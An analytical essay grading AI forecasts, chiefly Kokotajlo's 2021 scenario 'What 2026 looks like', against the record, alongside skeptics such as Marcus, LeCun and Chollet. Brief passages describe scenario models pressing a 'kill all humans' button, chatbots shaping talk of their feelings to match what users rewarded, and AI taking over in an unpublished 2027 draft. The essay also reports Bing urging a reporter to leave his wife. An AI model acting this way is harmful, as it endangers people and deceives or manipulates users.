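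Nobody can score Cotra's 2050 date yet, because transformative AI as she defines it has not arrived. In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT, she moved her median to 2040.

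## Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario and how it was scored

On 6 August 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo posted *What 2026 looks like* to LessWrong. He wrote it as a history of the next five years, covering chatbots, chip factories and an election, whereas Cotra's report of the year before had produced a date.

He wrote it for an online workshop run by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. Participants drafted "vignettes" (short histories of the future), read each other's drafts and objected to whatever seemed unrealistic. Kokotajlo described 2022 as realistically as he could, then wrote 2023 as if all of that had happened, and continued this way to 2026. He planned to keep going until the story reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc."

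Kokotajlo thought people discussed AI too abstractly, and that most stories about the future start from a chosen ending and work backwards. Writing forwards might show him that an outcome was more or less plausible than he had believed. This approach also forced him to make things up. At several points he found his own text implausible, could think of nothing better, and moved on.

Kokotajlo's story can't be given a Brier score because it has no probabilities, and he expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from it. If a story contains ten statements, each with an 80% chance of coming true if the earlier ones do, the chance that all ten come true is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A few misses therefore prove little, and it is fairer to ask how many statements came true and how hard they were to foresee. Kokotajlo challenged critics to produce a vignette from 2021 that was as detailed as his and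 more accurate.

### What he wrote for each year

He wrote that GPT-3 would be obsolete in 2022. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind would each have a model about the size of GPT-3, also trained on images and video, and fine-tuned to answer questions or hold a conversation. People would pay for chatbots because they were fun, though intellectuals would consider them shallow. Programmers would begin to build "bureaucracies", his word for programs that split a task among several calls to a language model.

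In Kokotajlo's scenario, the largest models in 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters, and training one would take a year and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Revenue would cover that cost within a year or so. The hype would be "insane", investors would invest heavily in apps that mostly did not work yet, and self-driving cars would seem no closer.

For 2024 he expected a lull. Nobody would train a much bigger model, and the largest training run would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The hype would fade because chatbots would already have most of the users they were going to get. New factories would ease the chip shortage, while the United States and China fought over chips with export controls and tariffs. Models would write notes to themselves as they worked, but the notes would wander off topic and turn into gibberish. Russia and political campaigns would use language models for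 propaganda on a large scale.

In Kokotajlo's scenario, AI would play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, as well as human experts in 2025. Researchers would achieve this by putting a language model inside a larger system and training the whole system with reinforcement learning. Developers would lose interest in making models bigger and work on making them run longer before answering. Safety researchers would set traps for the models, and some models would press a "kill all humans" button. Few people would be alarmed, because anyone could get a model to do almost anything.

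In 2026 the technology behind the Diplomacy-playing AI would produce assistants that finally worked. Hundreds of millions of people would talk to chatbots, the stock market would soar and chips would run short again, but world GDP would grow no faster than before. The internet would have split into four territories, one each for the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin, with their own censorship and propaganda. Chatbots would talk about their feelings in whatever way users and companies rewarded.

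The scenario's model sizes don't quite fit together. The largest models have half a trillion parameters in 2023, nothing substantially bigger appears in 2024, and in 2025 they are "trillions of parameters big already". A skeptic could have agreed with much of the story, including the shallow chatbots, the broken apps and the halt in model growth. Unlike the skeptics, Kokotajlo expected models to keep gaining abilities after they stopped growing, through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and longer running times. He was forecasting progress from changes of method, which matter little under the scaling hypothesis.

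### The 2025 evaluation

In February 2025 a LessWrong contributor published *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, which scores every statement in the entries for 2022 to 2024 that could count as a meaningful prediction, 35 in all. The averages in the last column come from the counts, with 2 points for a right statement and 1 for a partly right or ambiguous one.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong | Total | Average correctness |
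|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 1.34 |

The evaluator added the marks incorrectly, publishing totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong. The evaluator also gave the average correctness as 1.43 instead of 1.34, and may have swapped two digits or taken the average from an earlier set of marks. Either way, just over half the statements were right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024.

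The method came from Arb, a research consultancy that had graded the predictions of famous futurists. Each statement gets 0 to 2 for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty. Difficulty is 1 if the claim was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but on trend, 4 if it was above trend or unusually detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to extrapolate from. Multiplying the two gives a "smartness" score from 0 to 10.

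For 2023, the scenario predicted that revenue would be "high enough to recoup training costs within a year or so", which the evaluator thought one of the most impressive statements. By the end of that year OpenAI's revenue was running at over $2 billion a year, as Clara Collier (2026) notes in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo. GPT-4 had cost somewhat more than $100 million to train. In a hypothetical grading, one grader might call the statement unambiguously right (2) and above trend (4), for a score of 8. Another might mark it only partly right (1) because running the models for millions of users also costs money, which would halve the score to 4.

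The average smartness score was 3.37. The evaluator cited Arb's figures for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness, but called the comparison somewhat unfair. Asimov's predictions were for 36 years ahead on average, while none of the marked statements in Kokotajlo's scenario extended more than about three and a half years ahead.

Dividing average smartness by average correctness is more informative. It gives the average difficulty of the statements, weighted by how correct they were. This is 3.0 for Asimov and about 2.4 or 2.5 for Kokotajlo, depending on which figure for his average correctness is right. Kokotajlo's typical success was therefore about halfway between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". By the evaluator's marks, he was often right, but mostly about things that were not very hard to foresee. The difficulty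 marks may be too low, because events tend to look easier to predict after they have happened.

### How far to trust the marks

The evaluator acknowledged that marking the 35 statements took roughly an hour and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Some of the statements were hardly predictions, because it was unclear what would have made them false. For example, "The hype is building" became "In 2022, the hype is building".

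The checking was thin even for one of the most impressive statements, that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The evaluator first compared it with a model trained on 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 14 times less. A commenter pointed out the gap and suggested Grok-2, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 3 × 10²⁵. The evaluator agreed, and the forecast does look good against Grok-2. It implied an increase to about 160 times GPT-3's compute over four years. Andy Jones had expected a hundredfold increase within months, and Branwen had doubted that GPT-3 would start a race at all.

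The related claim, that companies would not train bigger models in 2024, is weaker. Collier pointed out that some did. A week before the evaluation appeared, xAI released Grok 3, which it said had used about ten times the compute of earlier leading models. Much of that training probably took place in 2024.

Other scores depend on who is judging. The evaluator thought one of the worst misses was the forecast that the hype would fade in 2024 because chatbots already had most of the users they would get. A commenter thought the same passage was "completely on the money". Whether the hype faded is subjective, but the evaluator was surely right about users, since OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's weekly users had doubled to 200 million in the year to August 2024.

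The score depends as much on which statements are counted as on how they are marked. Kokotajlo mentioned "Harris' election" in passing in his entry for 2024, and Kamala Harris lost that election, so an evaluator has to decide whether to count an aside like that. The evaluator also overlooked a forecast that the chatbot market would grow by more than 30% a year, which Kokotajlo had introduced with the words "I predict".

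An independent grader would help check the evaluator's marks, but the only one so far has been o3-mini, an OpenAI model that the evaluator tried on the entries for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness marks differed from the evaluator's by 0.75 on average, on a scale from 0 to 2. Marking every statement correct would have given an average difference of only 0.47, based on the evaluator's counts for those years. The model had no web search, so its marks are a poor check on the evaluator's.

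Eli Lifland, a highly ranked forecaster, also commented on the first set of marks, and the evaluator then changed several of them. Lifland did not review every statement carefully and does not endorse every mark. Less than six weeks later, he and Kokotajlo published *AI 2027*, the sequel to the scenario, with other co-authors. The only person known to have influenced the marks therefore had an interest in Kokotajlo's reputation, though there is no sign that he pushed them up.

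### Kokotajlo's own account

Kokotajlo told Collier that he had asked at each stage what the obvious next step was. Developers with a model that predicted text well could train it further to write text well, which would give them a chatbot. They could then let it write at length before answering, which he called "notes to self" and researchers now call chain of thought. After that, several models could call on each other and check each other's work. He called these groups bureaucracies, and they now go by names such as agent frameworks. He added that he "kind of got lucky with nailing the exact years".

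The order of those steps is his best result, and none of the essays by other believers contains anything like it. His summary gives him more credit on chain of thought than the text supports, because he foresaw the technique but underrated it. He described it some months before Google researchers showed that it worked, but he wrote that in 2024 it would not work "nearly as well as hoped". In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, and it did far better than its predecessors at mathematics and programming.

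He conceded three larger errors. The first was about propaganda, where he thinks he "basically missed". He had expected technology companies to keep using their products to steer political debate, and conservatives to build a separate internet in response. By his account, moderating political speech became unfashionable instead, and some of the companies began supporting Donald Trump. He is still very uncertain how much covert AI persuasion there is, since the people who run bot farms don't publish their results.

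Kokotajlo agreed that he had overestimated how fast companies could build chip factories. According to the evaluator, seven new chip plants opened between 2022 and 2024. Three of them seemed able to make chips useful for AI, and none could make the most advanced kind.

He also said he was "totally wrong" about games as the route to agents. He had pictured developers training language models on Diplomacy and video games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He now thinks he should have done some rough calculations first, because processing a game's images is expensive and few people would pay a chatbot to play Minecraft with them. Meta's Cicero did reach a high level at Diplomacy in 2022, three years earlier than he had predicted. Kokotajlo thinks Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched good players only while they didn't know they were playing against a machine.

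Collier suggested that bullish forecasters tend to underestimate how slowly things happen in the physical world. Kokotajlo called this a myth. He said he had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and there were already billions. He also said he had forecast no self-driving cars. That does show he wasn't optimistic about everything, but it is an odd forecast to cite in his defense, because it was fair for 2023 but already doubtful by the following spring, as was Branwen's similar forecast.

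He misjudged the pace of progress in both directions. Shortly after ChatGPT's launch, he admitted in the comments under *What 2026 looks like* that he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were. He was much too cautious about algorithms. He started from Cotra's figures, assumed somewhat faster progress, and wrote that by 2025 training a giant model would take a tenth of the compute it took in 2020. If better algorithms halve the compute needed every eight months, as later research estimates, the reduction over five years is about 180-fold.

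He also described an unpublished part of the forecast in the comments. When he wrote the scenario, his median date for AGI was around 2029, and in his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over the world. He shared this because he suspected that readers who expected AGI to be decades away were agreeing with the entries up to 2026 without noticing where they led. Nobody can score the unpublished part yet. When Collier asked how much his record should raise readers' confidence in his later forecasts, he answered "not zero, but not infinite either".

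### "He got it all right"

Scott Alexander gave the most quoted verdict on the scenario in *Introducing AI 2027*, the April 2025 Astral Codex Ten post announcing its sequel. He wrote that Kokotajlo "got it all right", then added "Okay, not literally all" and listed three misses. The scenario had the United States restricting chip exports to China in 2024 and AI beating people at Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in 2022. The wave of propaganda it predicted had not come. By the count published six weeks earlier, 16 of the 35 statements were not fully right, including the ones about chip factories and chatbot users, which Alexander left out.

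He also made AI in 2021 sound more primitive than it was, which exaggerates the difficulty of the forecast. He wrote that the scenario came two years before ChatGPT, when the gap was just under sixteen months. He wrote that a determined user could get an AI to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time, but GPT-3, given worked examples, could already add two-digit numbers reliably. And he wrote that only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to an AI, but the day after posting the scenario, Kokotajlo added a note saying that chatbots in China had 10 million active users.

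Alexander disclosed to his readers that he was a volunteer on the *AI 2027* team and helped to write and publicise it. His milder claim, that someone who didn't know the date could take the 2021 scenario for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the previous four years, is closer to the evidence.

### Other scenarios from the same circle

Nobody seems to have met Kokotajlo's challenge to produce a better vignette from 2021. This is weak evidence that his was exceptional, because hardly anyone was competing. Paul Christiano's stories of AI catastrophe, which many in the community admired, gave no dates or numbers, as Kokotajlo complained. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) records two small workshops and a collection of drafts, which the group had no systematic way to choose without bias. Readers could comment on the drafts' realism, but no one appears to have gone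 back to score them.

So it is impossible to say whether Kokotajlo's scenario was typical of that group's forecasts or the best of them. If a dozen people each write a detailed scenario, the most accurate one will look impressive partly by chance. But OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Alexander presents this as a sign that the company had noticed the scenario. If so, the scenario stood out before most of it had come true, which counts against chance as the explanation.

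The closest comparable forecast with published grades was made in 2022 by another LessWrong member, who knew more by then than Kokotajlo had in 2021. *Grading my 2022 predictions for 2025* (2025) gives a letter grade to each item in that year-by-year forecast. Only two of the eight predictions about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2024 earned a B+ or better. One was that AI would reach expert level on the MATH benchmark in 2023, when the best score was 84.3%. The other was that AI could write a book with a mostly consistent plot from a page of instructions, though a commenter objected that the example offered had needed months of human guidance. The forecaster concluded that he had expected faster progress than occurred.

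Some of the difference between the two forecasters comes from how specific their predictions were. The later forecaster predicted that by 2023 an AI would be able to earn an achievement in a randomly chosen video game most of the time, which was plainly false. Kokotajlo seldom made predictions that specific, and vague predictions are easier to score as correct.

Outside the community, the London investor Nathan Benaich and his colleagues publish an annual industry survey, the State of AI Report (2026), and grade its predictions for the next twelve months themselves. Counting a partial hit as half, they scored 57% on 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, and also 57% on those in the 2021 to 2023 editions, which cover roughly the years the evaluator marked. Kokotajlo scored 67% by the same rule. He was forecasting further ahead, which makes his result more impressive, but Benaich's team deliberately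 picks unlikely events, while Kokotajlo's list includes some that were nearly certain. If a stricter grader had marked seven of his 19 right statements "partly right", he would also have scored 57%.

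## What skeptics predicted and what happened

No outside skeptic is known to have written a year-by-year scenario like Kokotajlo's. Their forecasts come from papers, interviews and collections of questions that a model had answered badly. Their forecasts of what larger models would be unable to do mostly proved wrong, sometimes within months, but they were mostly right that larger models would keep stating falsehoods and behaving unpredictably. The same person often made both kinds of forecast in one article.

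### The cost of training

Jerome Pesenti, then head of AI at Facebook, accepted that larger models worked better but thought they would become too expensive. He told Wired in December 2019 that the cost of the top experiments was rising tenfold a year and had reached seven figures. At that rate it would pass $100 million in about two years. Pesenti said spending would not reach nine or ten figures because nobody could afford it, and that in many ways the field had already hit the wall.

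Pesenti was right that training costs could not keep growing tenfold a year. Epoch AI later estimated that the cost of the largest training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. But he misjudged how much companies would pay. Less than three years after the interview, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 at a cost of more than $100 million, and Amodei said in 2024 that some models then in training cost closer to $1 billion.

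### Meaning from text alone

The most careful argument against language models came from two linguists, Emily Bender of the University of Washington and Alexander Koller of Saarland University. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), they defined meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate by them:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Bender and Koller defined understanding an expression as recovering the communicative intent that goes with it. A language model's training data contains only expressions, so they concluded that the model cannot learn how expressions relate to intents, however much text it is trained on.

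Bender and Koller illustrated their argument with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns of the messages, then cuts the line and impersonates one of the islanders. It can keep up small talk. But when the other islander is attacked by a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus can't help, because it has never connected the words to bears or sticks.

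Bender and Koller's argument about meaning is hard to test, but they also made a testable prediction in an appendix. They asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", and it failed. They wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". That forecast was already wrong when the paper appeared in July 2020, because Brown and colleagues had reported about six weeks earlier that GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers almost perfectly.

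The general argument has done better, though the evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words, such as "left" and "north", in a grid written out as text. The model could use direction words it had not seen in the examples, even after the researchers rotated the grid, but not after they scrambled the link between words and directions. So GPT-3 had learned from text alone how the words relate to one another in space. The same survey reports that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. A person who understood the cipher would do about equally well on both.

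Some knowledge also appeared with scale. *Testing Causal Models of Word Meaning in GPT-3 and -4* (2023) reused questions from a 2004 psychology study about how an object's form, history and use together determine what it can do and what people call it. The researchers found no evidence that GPT-3 had this causal structure and some evidence that GPT-4 did. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a more controlled test, in which a model sees only a record of something's moves and has to work out the space it is moving in. Predictive models did this well when the space was a line but stopped doing so as the researchers added dimensions.

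Critics who think understanding requires a body can accept all of these results. The Conversation's *It takes a body to understand the world* argues that a model without hands can't work out that a paper map could be used to fan a flame, and can fake the answer only if it has seen something similar in text. On that view, a correct answer isn't evidence of understanding, so the view doesn't predict which answers a larger model will get right.

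### The object on the table

Yann LeCun believed in neural networks and in learning by prediction, but he doubted that text held enough information about the world. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in January 2022, he called training a machine to fill in missing pieces "our best shot" and said it had been "unbelievably successful" for language. He argued that teenagers learn to drive in about 20 hours because they already know, from watching the world, what will happen if they steer off a cliff. A cat learns much of the same physics with about 800 million neurons.

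LeCun gave the example of an object on a table, which anyone can see will move when someone pushes the table. He said he believed that no text in the world explains this, so a machine trained on text, even "your GPT 5000", is "never going to learn about this". Aschenbrenner later retold this as a prediction that GPT-5000 would be unable to reason about physical interactions at all. LeCun's general argument leans that way, but he said "never" only about the table example.

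LeCun's premise that no text explains why an object moves with the table it rests on was doubtful from the start, because physics textbooks often include an exercise about a box on the bed of an accelerating truck. Users soon showed OpenAI's chatbots answering the table question correctly, and current models usually add that the object may slide off if the push is hard enough. GPT-3.5's answers are better evidence than GPT-4's, because OpenAI trained GPT-4 on images as well as text. These demonstrations were informal, and the example became famous, so later models may have learned the answer from discussions of LeCun's mistake. Even so, few people now dispute that a model can learn this fact from text.

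LeCun put numbers on this argument in a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). He estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the optic nerves, at 20 megabytes a second. That is some 50 times more than the roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes of text used to train a large model. But bytes are a poor measure of useful information. Most of what a child sees in one second repeats the second before, while people wrote the text because they thought it worth recording.

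On the 2022 podcast, LeCun also ranked the basic physics of the world as the first problem to solve, and whatever sets humans apart from other animals, which many people take to be language and logic, as "number 634". Language models went on to pass law and biology exams while robots still moved less well than cats. In 2026 he said he had been surprised at how well simple prediction works for text (Manyika and LeCun 2026). He has not given up his larger claim that scaling up language models will not produce human-level AI. He repeated it in a 2025 talk quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, and that forecast is still open.

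### Questions the models got wrong

Gary Marcus tested models by asking them simple questions. Writing about GPT-2 for The Gradient in January 2020, he credited it with fluent prose and staying on topic, then showed that it could not follow events. When a prompt put two trophies on a table and added another, GPT-2 continued with a total of five. It gave a total of 24 cookies for four plates with one cookie each. It scored about 20.6% on a pilot benchmark he had presented the month before.

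Ilya Sutskever had told The New Yorker that perfectly predicting the next word would amount to understanding. Marcus replied that people constantly understand sentences they did not predict, as audiences did when Shakespeare compared someone to a summer's day. He argued that understanding means keeping track of which objects exist and what has happened to them, and he thought next-word prediction did not do this. It was still an open question whether a network might have to learn such tracking in order to predict well.

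Marcus set no date and named no task that a larger model would fail. He concluded that the field should consider investing in different approaches, and in *The Next Decade in AI* (2020) he soon proposed a hybrid system with built-in knowledge and explicit reasoning. GPT-3 came out three months later. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote that the model had no idea what it was talking about. One of their prompts described a thirsty person with a cold who has accidentally mixed a little grape juice into some cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies.

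Marcus and Davis disclosed that they had designed the questions to be hard and first tried them on a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions it answered sensibly and kept no record of them. Their list shows that GPT-3 could fail at everyday reasoning, but not how often. It also makes the next model look better than it is. GPT-2's answers varied between trials, so a question chosen because the model got it wrong once has a fair chance of being answered correctly the second time, even if the model hasn't improved.

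Scott Alexander went back to these lists in June 2022. In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, he described a cycle in which Marcus finds simple tasks that a model fails, a bigger model does them, and the critics find slightly harder ones. He wrote that later versions had quickly fixed most of the flaws on Marcus's lists. In a reply quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given question correctly, but saw no sign that the underlying problem had gone away. In *Gaslighting and reality in AI*, Marcus still stands by the 2019 diagnosis "100%". He also points out that LeCun, who later made a similar complaint about text, had at the time dismissed Marcus's examples as a weakness with numbers.

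That summer the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker also doubted, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more*, that each larger GPT would avoid the blunders of the one before. He said no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief, except to show off the program. A year later a New York judge fined two lawyers over a brief they had prepared with ChatGPT, which had invented the cases it cited. By then people were using the technology for the work Pinker named, but it was failing in the way skeptics had warned about.

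In June 2022, Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, described in The Economist some nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. It gave a record time for walking across the English Channel and a date for the second time the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt. Hofstadter called the model "cluelessly clueless", because it had no idea that it had no idea. He argued that anyone with a concept of a bridge would object to the bridge question. Within days, a LessWrong contributor found that GPT-3 would flag such questions as nonsense if the prompt told it that it could. Hofstadter had mistaken the model's default behavior for a limit on what it could recognize.

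He made no forecast in that article, but in an interview published in mid-2023 he said he had once thought machines rivalling the human mind were very distant, perhaps centuries off. He now thought they might soon overtake people, and he described the collapse of his core beliefs as traumatic. Few prominent skeptics have changed their minds so publicly.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

Marcus made his best-known claim about scaling in Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published on 10 March 2022, a year before GPT-4. He argued that Kaplan and colleagues had measured how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He called the scaling laws observations that "might not hold forever", like Moore's law for computer chips. Kaplan's team had said much the same about their own formulas.

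Marcus also had a fair complaint about the other side's forecasts. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously do better within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist. In a late 2021 competition to play NetHack, a dungeon game that generates a new map every time, a program built on hand-written rules beat the best neural network by about three to one.

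Marcus's testable claim was that scaling was starting to falter on toxicity, truthfulness, reasoning and common sense. He relied mainly on DeepMind's paper about Gopher, which had found that logical and mathematical reasoning gained less from scale than other skills did. The prediction failed for reasoning and common sense. Google researchers had published their first results on step-by-step prompting six weeks before his essay. GPT-4 later solved 92% of the school mathematics problems in GSM-8K, against 57% for GPT-3.5, though OpenAI had trained it on part of that set. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events, GPT-4 scored above the narrow range where earlier models had been stuck.

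Marcus's predictions about truthfulness held up much better. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 includes results on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5, and most of the improvement came from training on human feedback. TruthfulQA is the most direct test of his claim about scale and truth, and a much larger model gained little on it from pretraining alone, as he had written.

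He has since said, in an interview with Communications of the ACM, that the essay was about why scaling would not reach AGI. That description is narrower than the essay, in which he argues that general AI will need symbols as well as neural networks, but also describes limits that deep learning was supposedly reaching in early 2022.

### Seven predictions for GPT-4

Marcus published his most useful forecasts in *What to Expect When You're Expecting … GPT-4* on Christmas Day 2022, eleven weeks before GPT-4's release. He guaranteed that "minds will be blown". He knew several people who had tried the model, so he too had some private evidence, though it was second-hand. He then listed seven "dark predictions".

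| Prediction, shortened | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It will be reckless, hard to control and prone to stupid errors that are hard to foresee | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, running on an early GPT-4, urged a reporter to leave his wife | Right |
| 2. It will solve many old test items, but its reasoning about the physical, psychological and mathematical worlds will be unreliable, and so will its medical advice | It beat the pass mark on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam by over 20 points, yet scored below a blank paper on the AMC 10 | Mostly right |
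| 3. Fluent falsehoods will be common and easy to induce, and guardrails will be too weak or too strong | The news-rating company NewsGuard got it to repeat 100 of 100 false stories, against 80 for GPT-3.5 | Right |
| 4. Programmers will not be able to connect its output reliably to other software | OpenAI launched plugins nine days after release, but in its own later test a 2023 version followed complex output formats less than 40% of the time | Partly right |
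| 5. It will not be AGI, and without aids it will not beat Cicero at Diplomacy, drive a car reliably or run a versatile household robot | No one showed it doing any of these | Right |
| 6. Aligning it with human values will remain unsolved, and users will find hidden bias within months | Medical researchers reported racial and gender bias in its clinical answers that summer | Right |
| 7. Language models will be only part of an eventual AGI, and within a decade the field will turn to combining them with other techniques | The decade ends in 2032 | Open |

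By the table's scoring, Marcus got four of the six predictions that had come due right and was at least partly right on the other two, a better rate than Kokotajlo's for 2022 to 2024. But he was predicting less than three months ahead, and ChatGPT already had almost all of these faults. Anyone who predicted that the next model would have the same faults, only fewer of them, would have scored about the same. His wording is also loose ("a significant number" of errors), which makes several of the predictions hard to prove wrong.

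The skeptics' third prediction, that language models would keep making false statements, was less obvious then than it looks now, because some informed people expected the opposite. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who was by then running the Californian start-up Inflection AI, predicted in June 2023 that false statements by language models would be "largely eliminated by 2025". In April 2025 OpenAI reported that its new model o3, which was better at mathematics and programming than its predecessor o1, gave false answers to 33% of a set of questions about public figures, against 16% for o1. The questions were chosen to provoke errors, so the rate in ordinary use was lower.

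In his fourth point, Marcus also underestimated the value of a connection that works most of the time. Such a connection is useful if the software can check the result and try again, and programmers built many products on GPT-4 that way. Customers often accepted much less reliability than his argument required.

### Chollet's benchmark

François Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into new skills. By that definition, a useful test must give every participant problems they have not practised.

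François Chollet's 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence" introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later renamed ARC-AGI-1), which is unrelated to the grade-school science test also called ARC. Each task shows about three pairs of small colored grids. The solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one task, the rule is to fill every enclosed area with yellow. Every cell of the answer must be correct. Most people find the puzzles easy, and each has its own rule, so memorising earlier ones helps less than usual. Lex Fridman asked Yann LeCun about the test in 2022, and LeCun said it was outside his radar and not really relevant in the short term.

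The scores below come from ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the test. The systems were not all tested on exactly the same hidden set of puzzles.

| System | Date | How it worked | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Pretraining | 0% | – |
| Winner of the first contest | 2020 | Search through hand-written operations | about 20% | – |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Pretraining and fine-tuning | 5% | – |
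| OpenAI's o3, preview version | December 2024 | Long reasoning, trained by reinforcement | 76% to 88% | – |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | Much larger pretraining | 10% | about 1% |
| OpenAI's o3, released version | April 2025 | Long reasoning, on a smaller budget | 53% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | Long reasoning, several lines at once | 96% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | Long reasoning | 98% | 77% |

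From GPT-3 to GPT-4.5, developers increased pretraining compute by several orders of magnitude, and scores on François Chollet's ARC test rose by ten points. Over the same years, MMLU and the bar exam went from hard for models to nearly solved. Chollet had designed ARC so that scaling up pretraining would do little to raise scores, and that held for five years. No other skeptic's forecast about abilities held for so long.

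Other methods raised the scores. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a Berkeley safety group, had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. He got about 50% on a public set. Entrants in that year's contest reached similar scores on the hidden puzzles by further training a small model on each puzzle's own examples. OpenAI's o3 then scored above 75%, and about 88% with 172 times as much compute, which cost thousands of dollars a puzzle. Fourteen months later Gemini 3.1 Pro did better for about 50 cents a puzzle, and the best models have stayed at about 98% since.

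Chollet released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, with puzzles that combine several rules. The average person who took it scored about 60%. The first reasoning models scored in single digits, and Google's best system reached 85% within eleven months. Some of that speed may come from familiarity with this kind of puzzle. ARC Prize noticed that Gemini 3 used the benchmark's usual code for colors in its reasoning, though the prompt had not mentioned colors. This suggests that its training data included many such puzzles.

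Chollet was right about pretraining but less right about where the solution would come from. In June 2024 he told Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years, partly because language models had drawn attention and money away from other research. Six months later OpenAI's o3, a language model, passed his test. He accepted the result at once and called it a genuine breakthrough. He also read it as support for his view, because o3 seemed to search through possible solutions while working on each puzzle instead of recalling a stored pattern.

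## Why many predictions on both sides cannot be scored

In June 2022 Scott Alexander and Gary Marcus argued for about a week over whether GPT-3 made mistakes because of a lasting limit or only because it was still too small. Both published their prompts and how they graded the answers, which makes this the best-documented dispute of its kind from the period. But it produced no result that would have forced either man to concede.

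### The rerun of Marcus's prompts

Alexander was defending a bet about image generators, and he used Marcus's old lists of failed prompts as evidence that such flaws soon disappear. On Astral Codex Ten, he tested OpenAI's newest version of GPT-3 on nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed and six that the 2020 version of GPT-3 had failed, all copied word for word. He also tried similar questions, in case OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples.

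Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, objected that Alexander had retested only failures, so he could find improvement but not decline. They reran their whole 2020 set and found both. Asked how many frogs are on a log if six are sitting there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five. In 2023, the LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* tested GPT-4 on Alexander's 15 prompts.

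| Tester and date | Model | Prompts | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus and Davis, August 2020 | GPT-3 | 157 runs of about 80 prompts | 71 (45%) |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4.5 |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| LessWrong, 2023 | GPT-4 | The 15 in Alexander's post | 15 |

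The two sets of results from 2022 conflict less than they seem to. If the newer GPT-3 had a 50% chance of getting each prompt right, which was its rate on the full set, it would get at least four of Alexander's six right about one time in three. Chance could just as easily produce the five-point gain that Davis and Marcus measured.

In *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (2020), Marcus and Davis called their own totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged researchers from using their set of prompts to measure progress. Two years later they used it to measure progress themselves, though they were answering a critic who had used a smaller and more biased sample.

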